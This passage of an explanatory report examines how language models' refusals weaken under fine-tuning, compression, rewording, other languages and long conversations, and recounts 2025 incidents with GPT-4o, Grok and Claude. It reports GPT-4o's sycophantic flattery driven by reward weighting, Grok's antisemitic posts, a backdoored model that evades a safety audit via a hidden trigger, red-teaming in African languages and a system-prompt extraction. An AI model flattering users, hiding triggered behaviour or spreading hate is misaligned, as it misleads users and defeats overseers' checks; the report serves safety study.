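Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from any fine-tuning, including the worst direction. They apply randomised smoothing, the method from the section on cameras, to weights instead of pixels. Let p be the average safety score of copies with random noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance D, the average score of noisy copies of the fine-tuned model is at least

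Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers show that p is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. As with the pictures, a p of 0.9 gives a factor of 1.28, so the guaranteed score falls to one half when D reaches 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038.

The guaranteed score falls to one half at a very small distance. The random noise itself moves seven billion weights by 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 250, which is some 65,000 times as far. With the step size that the 2023 study used for Llama-2, a single training update can shift each weight by roughly 0.00002. For seven billion weights, that gives a D of about 1.7, more than 400 times the distance at which the guaranteed score falls to one half.

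The guarantee therefore holds for weight changes in every direction, but it is too weak to show that any normal fine-tuning run is safe, and Chen and colleagues call it loose. It applies to copies of the model with noise added to their weights, so a company would have to add noise to the weights it deploys.

The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to the noise level σ, so making models tolerate more noise would help. Chen and colleagues trained a small model of 127 million weights, adding noise to the weights throughout training. It tolerated noise better than a model trained in the usual way and lost less of its general abilities in later fine-tuning. But it had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would preserve that too.

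### Compression to lower precision

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. *Quantisation* rounds the weights to fewer bits so the model needs less memory. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values before scaling. Some systems also round the *activations*, the intermediate values that the model calculates while processing a prompt.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, compressed Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it with requests from HarmBench, another public set. They judged the replies with HarmBench's classifier, with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and by searching for typical refusal phrases.

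| Version | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase | Accuracy on 11 ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 67.8% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% | 65.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% | 56.0% |

Quantising the weights to 4 bits about doubled the harmful-response rate on HarmBench, while average accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points. A company might accept that loss of accuracy to use cheaper hardware and never check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Quantising the activations to 4 bits as well reduced general ability so much that most companies would notice.

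The choice of test affects these figures considerably. In Peng's experiments, the same model answered 0.38% of AdvBench requests with a protective system prompt, compared with 10.7% of HarmBench requests here. The judges also disagree about the most heavily compressed version, perhaps because some of its replies are no longer refusals but are too garbled to be useful.

Compression does not always do this much harm. After Liu and colleagues gave the model 100 extra steps of safety training, rounding its weights to 4 bits raised its HarmBench rate only from 6.7% to 9.0%. Chen and colleagues also cite several studies in which language models tolerated common changes to their weights, which fits Chen and colleagues' own finding of broad basins. Such tolerance doesn't by itself prove that refusals survive, but the HarmBench results suggest that the damage depends heavily on how much margin the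 model had before compression.

Random noise in the weights did not cause a sudden collapse in these tests either. As the noise doubled, the HarmBench rate rose from 14.7% to 16.7%. The sudden collapse that Peng's group found may occur beyond this range, but the slow rise shows that refusals can also weaken before any collapse.

### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's training data. In the 2023 study, adding 250 of them to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5's harmful-response rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more than 250 brought no clear benefit. It remained about four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

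The method worked better in tests by Peng and colleagues, who combined 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones. Afterwards, Llama-2 answered 0.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna answered 1.3%. In a 2023 study that used the same proportions, the rate for GPT-3.5 was 23.0%. The two studies used different models, test requests and ways of judging replies, so a company cannot assume that it will get the better result.

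Other methods restrict what fine-tuning can change. In 2024, Qi and colleagues added a penalty that mainly keeps the probabilities of a response's first five tokens close to those of the original model. After training on conversation summaries, Llama-2's rate of harmful answers was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it. The penalty barely affected the quality of the summaries, but it reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%.

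Bach and colleagues compared several restrictions over their four tasks, along with their own method of training only on the fifth of the examples whose push is closest to the median:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty for changed token probabilities | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
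| New updates at right angles to earlier ones | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Examples with a median push | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The penalty for changed probabilities had almost no effect here, although a similar one worked well in the 2024 study. The earlier penalty was much stronger on the first five tokens than on the rest, which would explain the difference if refusals depend on those tokens. But the two studies also used different models and tasks.

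Choosing examples with a median push gave the lowest rates, with no loss of average task performance on the two Qwen models and almost none on Llama-3.1. It required 51% more computation and still left Llama-3.1 at 18.3%, several times its rate before fine-tuning. Part of the benefit comes from using fewer examples, since even a random selection lowered Llama-3.1's rate by 12 points.

Liu and colleagues try to widen the safety margin before a customer receives the model. They add a refinement stage after ordinary safety training. At each step, they shift the weights by a small random amount in one direction and then in the opposite one, compare how well the safety behaviour holds up, and move the weights in the direction that better preserved it. The refinement adds only about 13% to the safety training time.

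The gains from refinement are small. With 4-bit weights and activations, ordinary safety training had already reduced the HarmBench rate from 25.7% to 14.7%, and refining the most sensitive layers lowered it to 12.3%. With only the weights at 4 bits, the rate stayed at 9.0%. Refining all layers gave 14.0% with 4-bit weights and activations and 6.7% with only the weights at 4 bits, so neither version was better for both kinds of compression. The main experiments cover compression and noise but not fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the method would protect a customised model.

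Since no remedy reliably restores the original rate, a company needs to test refusals again after every change to the weights or the system prompt. Qi and colleagues recommended such an audit in 2023 and said models that fail it should not be deployed. They also showed that someone who hides a weakness can defeat the audit. One manipulated model had a harmful-response rate of 4.2% on the ordinary test but 63.3% when a hidden trigger was present. This is less of a concern for routine changes, because nobody is trying to conceal the damage.

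The size of a safety test limits what can be concluded from a pass. If a model answers none of 330 harmful requests, the tester can be 95% confident only that it would answer fewer than about 0.9% of similar requests. A service using that model and receiving 10,000 such requests a day could still answer about 90 of them.

A pass also doesn't show how much margin is left for the next change. With Peng's settings, a test of altered copies needs about 4,800 answers (three directions, 20 steps in each and 80 requests per step), about 15 times as many as the 330-request test. Random directions can overstate the margin, so the company could also test along the direction in which its own fine-tuning moved the weights. If refusals collapse at 1.2 times the distance the model has already moved, the safety factor in that direction is 1.2. A different dataset would move the weights in a different direction,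 so the company would have to measure the factor again for each new run.

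## Language models under reworded questions and long conversations

A language model's answers can change even when its weights stay the same, because users write differently. They misspell words, switch languages, or keep a single conversation going for weeks. A model that gave correct or safe answers in testing can therefore give wrong or harmful ones in use.

### The same question with a typing error

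A language model receives text as tokens, and a misspelling or an extra space can change the tokens a word is split into. The model then calculates slightly different probabilities for its reply. The answer usually stays the same, but if two answers were nearly tied, a small shift can make the other one more likely.

Measuring the safety margin for such changes requires a way to measure their size, such as counting the altered words. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) puts typing errors into up to k randomly chosen words of a prompt, or replaces exactly k words with equivalents. A tester can then raise k step by step until the answer changes.

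*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in widely used tests by introducing typing and spacing errors, putting stray characters around the prompt, adding text such as an emotional phrase, or having GPT-4o paraphrase the question. Of the altered questions that a judge model and three experts checked, 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer them.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to the most damaging variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

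| Model | Typing and spacing | Stray characters | Added text | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
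| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Typing and spacing errors lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. These figures are for the worst variant of each kind of error, so chance makes the losses look somewhat larger than they are.

Stronger models seem less sensitive to wording, but not reliably. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 lost half as much on average as the 8-billion version, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least of all. But Qwen's smallest model did better than its middle one, and GPT-5 lost more than Qwen's largest. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better with more. Both commercial models date from 2025, so the results don't show how sensitive their successors are.

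Paraphrases barely affected most models here, perhaps because GPT-4o rewords questions into more standard language that models process more easily. But *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports losses of 6 to 10 points on school science questions for two models with 7 billion weights.

### Fragile answers or rigid marking

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from how testers mark answers. In many multiple-choice tests, the marking program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options instead of checking a written reply. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six tests, using 12 templates that changed the wording of the instructions or labelled the options with numbers instead of letters.

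With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked the replies against the correct answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Human markers largely agreed with Gemini's marks.

A later study, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), supports this objection. It scores each answer option by the paraphrase to which the model assigns the highest probability, out of several. This narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores in four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

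Rigid marking probably doesn't explain all the losses in *Brittlebench*, however. Romanou and colleagues asked the models to write the letter of their answer instead of comparing probabilities, although a correct answer in an unexpected format could still have been marked wrong. They also altered the questions, while Hua's group mainly varied the instructions around them.

A stable average can also hide unstable answers. Suppose two models answer 100 questions in ten wordings each. Model A gets the same 80 questions right in every wording. Model B gets each question right in eight of the ten wordings, but the two wordings it fails on vary between questions in such a way that it also scores 80 in every wording. The average scores of both models have zero spread across wordings, but whether model B answers a given question correctly depends entirely on the wording.

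Romanou and colleagues distinguish such cases by splitting the variance of the individual marks, which are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance across wordings of the same question

The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. In model A, all of it comes from differences between questions, and in model B, all of it comes from the wording. In the real models, wording accounted for up to about half of the variance. This is an upper limit, because each prompt was run only once and some of the variation attributed to wording may have been random.

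Hua's results show the same pattern. Human markers checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the science questions, each asked in 12 templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 43 questions. On the other seven, it was right in some templates and wrong in others, even though its average accuracy barely changed. On a harder test, this happened with 24 of 50 questions.

### Harmful requests in different words

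Wording also affects whether a model refuses, and so does chance. A chatbot usually picks each word at random, favoring the more probable ones, so it can refuse a request many times and then give a harmful answer to the same request. A test that records one reply per request can't measure this risk.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of a harmful answer separately for each request. They took 309 harmful requests and had a separate model reword each one in 25 ways that kept the meaning and did not try to get around safeguards. They then tested open models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

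Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. The published examples are extreme because they show the worst rewrite of each request. The lowest estimates are also uncertain, since a one-in-a-million failure would hardly ever appear in the 10,000 replies the researchers used as a check.

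The company's instructions can matter as much as the user's wording. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested seven open models with 520 harmful requests, adding or removing one part of the prompt at a time. One part was a short instruction to be cautious and harmless. In one set of tests, three of the six models with complete data gave harmful answers significantly more often without this instruction, one gave slightly fewer, and two showed no significant difference.

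These tests used deliberately hostile prompts, so their harmful-response rates don't describe ordinary use. They show that one rate from one prompt format is a poor summary of a model's safety, and that the same change in format can raise the rate in one model and lower it in another. Machado and colleagues also reviewed 40 earlier papers on model safety and found that only about a tenth analysed their harmful-response rates statistically.

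Switching languages changes a request more than altering its spelling does. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, gave six models the same 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers rated the replies. Most models gave harmful responses more often in the Nigerian languages than in English. GPT-4o Mini's harmful-response rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English.

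The native speakers also noted whether each model had understood the request. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. If a model understands 28% of requests and gives harmful answers to half of those, its measured harmful-response rate is 14%. Better training in Yoruba could raise that rate to 50% without weakening the model's safety training. A low harmful-response rate is therefore evidence of safety only if the model also understands the language.

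### The refusal margin at each word

Harmful-response rates record only whether a model failed, so they don't show how close its refusals came to failing. The model's internal scores give a finer measure. Before each word, a language model assigns every possible token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, compare two short lists of words, one typical of refusing and one typical of complying. Reversing the sign of their formula makes a positive margin mean safety:

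refusal margin = average score of refusing words − average score of complying words

Suppose each kind has just one word, and the refusing word scores 12 and the complying word 9, for a margin of 3. A word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the refusing word is e³ (about 20) times as likely as the complying word.

| Margin | Chance of refusing | Reply if the model always takes the likelier word |
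|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | Refuses |
| 1 | 73% | Refuses |
| −1 | 27% | Complies |

The replies don't change as the margin falls from 3 to 1, but the scores do, so they can give an early warning.

A tester could measure this margin for many wordings of the same request and calculate a reliability index, β, from the results. If the margin averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, β is 3 and the margin falls below zero for about 0.1% of wordings, assuming a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1.5, β is 2 and the share rises to 2.3%.

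In tests on four open models, Park and colleagues found that the margin over the first five tokens helped predict whether the whole reply would be harmful. When they compared a random harmful reply with a random safe one, this early margin ranked the two correctly about 77% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that safety training mainly affects an answer's opening words. But the requests were attacks, so the results don't show how far ordinary rewording moves the margin. Measuring the margin also requires the scores of specific words, so the usual short list of the most likely tokens isn't enough.

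### ChatGPT in long conversations

In a long conversation, each prompt contains the earlier messages, including the model's own replies. After hundreds of messages, the prompt may look nothing like the examples used in safety training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *TRACE* that two models can do equally well on the fixed examples in their training data even when one never fails in a conversation and the other fails at every turn.

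OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

OpenAI said it was publishing the statement because people had recently used ChatGPT during acute crises. The same day, the parents of a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies liability. The company named no case in the statement and made no finding about the cause of any death, so the statement is evidence only of a general weakness in the product.

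The company also admitted that a separate program, which blocks unsafe replies, sometimes let them through because it underestimated their severity. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week later, announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to models that reason for longer before answering. It also announced parental controls, including alerts to parents if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress.

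OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) tested models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated test rated 91% of the updated model's replies as desirable, compared with 77% for the previous version. In a separate set of long conversations, the latest models remained more than 95% reliable, but OpenAI gave no figure for earlier models.

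OpenAI selected the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed on their quality only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 out of every 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. In long conversations where the danger became clear only gradually, safe responses increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

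All these figures are OpenAI's own, and it didn't publish the starting rates. The earlier rate of safe responses in the self-harm tests can't have been above two thirds, though, because a 50% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. The October figure of over 95% came from a different set of conversations, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a high score on one set of long conversations doesn't rule out serious weaknesses in others.

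### From risk per turn to risk per conversation

If a model has the same chance p of failing at each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure in T turns is

1 − (1 − p)^T

With p at 1 in 1,000, the risk grows as follows:

| Turns | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The turns of a real conversation are not independent, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. One harmful reply can make another more likely, and a refusal can strengthen later refusals. Li and colleagues show that the formula still gives a minimum risk if the chance of failure at each turn, given no earlier failure, is at least p.

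Short tests can therefore badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the chance of failure rises evenly from 1 in 10,000 at the first turn to 19 in 10,000 at the thousandth. Extrapolating from the opening turns would give a 9.5% risk of failure over the whole conversation. But the average chance per turn is 1 in 1,000, so the true risk is about 63%.

The formula can also overstate the risk when failures cluster. Suppose one user in 1,000 writes in a way that makes the model fail at every turn, and no other user sees a failure. The average rate per turn is again 1 in 1,000, but only 0.1% of conversations contain a failure, however long they last.

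The expected number of failures doesn't depend on whether the failures are independent. If a model fails on one request in a million, 100 million requests a day will produce an average of 100 failures a day. If the failures are independent, the daily number will usually be between 80 and 120. But if a faulty update causes 10,000 failures on one day in a hundred and none on the other days, the daily average is also 100. An operator who looked at a normal week would probably see no failures.

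A slowly escalating conversation could also cause a common-cause failure of the model's training and the blocking program, because no single message looks severe.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A tester who wants to know whether failures are as rare as one in 10,000 has to collect a great many replies. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests and first recorded one reply to each, always taking the likeliest word. They then generated 10,000 random replies per request. The harmful-response column shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer:

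| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so they used *importance sampling*, a standard method for rare events. They generated replies with an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each reply to correct for the change.

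Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, and the altered copy does so half the time. A tester who samples 500 replies from the original model has only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one. The same number from the altered copy would include about 250. Each of these is 5,000 times less likely in the original model, so the tester counts it as 1/5,000 of a harmful reply. Dividing the total, 250/5,000, by the 500 replies sampled gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's actual rate.

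The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights and depends on another model to identify harmful replies. The estimate can also be far too low if the altered copy rarely produces a kind of failure that occurs in the original.

Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests. If a fraction F of requests has a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the other 70% well. However, they appear to have split the reworded requests at random, which would put versions of nearly every original request in both groups. Entirely new kinds of request would be harder to predict.

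A forecast like this is still an estimate. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead calculate limits on the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. If none of n sampled replies is harmful, the standard upper limit is

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

Here α is the accepted chance of error. If α is 1% and all 10,000 replies in a test are harmless, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.053%, or about 1 in 1,900. Lowering this limit to one in a million would take 5.3 million replies without a failure.

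The limit also applies only to the settings used in the test. Nazeri's group tried the same request at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They found no harmful answers at the lower temperature and four at the higher one. A company that raises the temperature to make replies more varied could therefore weaken the model's refusals.

When a test finds no failures, sampling gives a lower limit of zero on the risk of a harmful answer. Nazeri and colleagues obtain a higher limit by searching for harmful answers and adding up their exact probabilities. If the model reaches a harmful opening through three tokens with probabilities of 2%, 10% and 5%, that opening has a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001, so the total risk is at least 1 in 10,000, assuming the judge is right that the opening is harmful. Such a limit can prove that a model fails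 a given safety standard but not that it meets one, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

### The cost in needless refusals

A developer can widen the refusal margin by making the model refuse more readily, but then it also turns down harmless requests. Suppose a system gives each request a danger score, and the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. One request in 1,000 is harmful. For a million requests:

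| Refuse above a score of | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 159 | About 23,000 |
| 1 | 23 | About 158,000 |

Lowering the threshold stops 136 more harmful answers but causes about 136,000 more needless refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. It could be reasonable for weapons instructions, but many of the people refused might have needed help with topics such as medication or suicide prevention.

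The tradeoff is much less severe if the system distinguishes the two groups better. If harmful requests averaged 5 instead of 3 and the threshold were 2.5, the system would answer about six harmful requests and refuse about 6,200 harmless ones.

Real requests are harder to sort into harmful and harmless than standard tests suggest. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tried to identify harmful prompts from the internal activations of nine models before the models answered. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, their method rated the harmful one as more dangerous in about 95% of cases. On a harder set that included requests from real users, that figure fell to 88%. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in one of their tests, a million harmless requests would cause 50,000 false alarms.

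Park and colleagues also tried stopping replies when the early refusal margin looked dangerous. This reduced harmful answers in their tests from 39.6% to 13.1% without stopping any reply to a plainly worded harmless request. Borderline questions are a stricter test because a harmless request can share most of its words with a harmful one.

OpenAI accepts some false alarms in detecting dangerous conversations. When it added the safety notes in 2026, it also checked ordinary conversations and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. That suggests little harm to everyday chats, but the company did not publish how many harmless requests ChatGPT wrongly refused.

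## Routine updates that changed chatbots in 2025: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude

A chatbot's answers can also change for many users at once when its developer makes a routine update to the model, its instructions or the servers it runs on. In 2025 such updates went wrong at three companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and Anthropic's Claude gave some users worse answers for weeks. All three companies tested their chatbots before release, and each later published an explanation.

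### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

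OpenAI trains such an update in two steps. The model first learns from example answers. Then, in *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own answers to a prompt, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine which answer is rated highest when different answers score best on different signals.

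OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no weights or scores.

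An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on expected user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

candid answer = 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering answer = 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The candid answer leads by 2 − 6w, so its margin runs out when w reaches one third. Suppose w starts at 0.25, and each of three changes in effect adds 0.04:

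| Changes in the update | w | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 7.25 | 6.75 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.29 | 7.13 | 6.87 | 0.26 |
| Two | 0.33 | 7.01 | 6.99 | 0.02 |
| All three | 0.37 | 6.89 | 7.11 | −0.22 |

The candid answer scores higher when a developer tests each change separately, but the flattering answer scores slightly higher when all three are combined. Reinforcement learning repeats this comparison over many prompts, so even a small lead keeps pushing the model toward flattery. In a real model, the order would reverse for some requests before others, so flattery could spread gradually instead of appearing all at once.

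In principle, a developer can measure this margin before training starts by collecting pairs of candid and flattering answers and scoring them with both the old and the new combination of rewards. If the candid answers' average lead shrinks from 0.50 to 0.02, the next change is risky even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

### The tests that passed and the testers who had doubts

Results from OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly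 differed from the ones the company wanted.

OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings. If users liked flattery, that could mislead both the training and the test, which makes this a common-cause failure.

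The best warning came from some of the expert testers who try out each model before release. They said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, three days after the first users received the update, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

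A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback, and suggested that differences between the two versions could have caused the flattery. His comparison can't show whether they did, because OpenAI had changed the prompt as an emergency measure and some of the differences may be part of the repair.

### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

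Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when a user tags it in a post. xAI (2025) traced Grok's antisemitic posts to an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code that runs before the bot sees a post, and unexpectedly added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. It did not change the model's weights. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 PM the next day, about 16 hours later.

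In 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", praised Hitler and repeated stereotypes about Jews, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. xAI experimented with removing individual instructions and blamed three of them: not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post in the reply, and to answer like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions sometimes led Grok to ignore its core values to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

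Until 7 July, Grok's usual instructions and training had kept most of its replies within bounds. The lines added in the update made its tone depend on the earlier posts in a thread. This does little harm in a thread about football, but in an extremist thread it makes the reply more extreme, and that reply may then become context for the next one. Neo-Nazi accounts noticed and goaded Grok into worse statements. The update was a routine perturbation, but it left the bot with little margin against deliberate attacks.

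xAI describes thorough testing. Before a new model goes live, staff test it alone and then connected to the bot, with its system prompt and against the range of users found on X. But xAI does not explain whether the code update of 7 July went through any of these tests. If it didn't, the tests covered a different prompt from the one Grok was using that night.

Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, so detection took at most 13 hours. The bot then stayed online for at least three more hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes Musk saying on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". His explanation fits xAI's later account but leaves out what had made the bot so compliant.

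### What outsiders could verify about Grok

xAI had made another change only days earlier, this time in public. Over the weekend of 4 July it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated", and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It removed the first of these instructions on 8 July. NPR linked the antisemitic posts to this change, and so did Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, whereas xAI's explanation blames only the instructions added on the night of 7 July.

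The timing somewhat supports xAI's account, since the public instruction was in place by 6 July and the bot's worst day was 8 July. The added lines also lacked the condition that a claim must be well substantiated.

Still, the weekend change may have contributed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, described complaints about Grok's political answers on the morning of 8 July. The New York Times also tested how edits to the prompt affected such answers. According to The Decoder's summary, Grok reversed its answer on whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 after xAI told it to be politically incorrect. One short instruction can clearly shift a chatbot's answers, though this question was about politics, not Jews or Hitler. Both changes were active on 8 July, and xAI removed both that day, so nobody outside the company could separate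 their effects.

Outsiders couldn't confirm the added lines either. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompt in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised modification made the bot repeatedly bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people who are politically correct appears nowhere in the published history. Its absence is consistent with xAI's claim that separate code added the line, and would be unsurprising if the line predated May. But it also means that the published prompt was not everything Grok received. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

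The posts caused trouble even after xAI had deleted the instructions. About a week later, xAI reported that its newer model, Grok 4, searched the internet when asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's statement that it had adjusted the prompts again.

### Claude's misrouted requests

The update that most degraded Claude's answers was to its servers, and it left the model and its instructions unchanged. In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing one group of servers for a *context window* (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of a million tokens. From 5 August, a routing fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to these servers, including short requests that belonged elsewhere, and the answers were worse.

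On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to *load balancing*, the distribution of requests among servers. It unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context group. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour, on 31 August, up from 0.8% before the change.

The fault of 5 August had already weakened the routing that kept answer quality stable. Without that fault, the load-balancing change would presumably have been harmless. Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly, or why the change sent them so many more.

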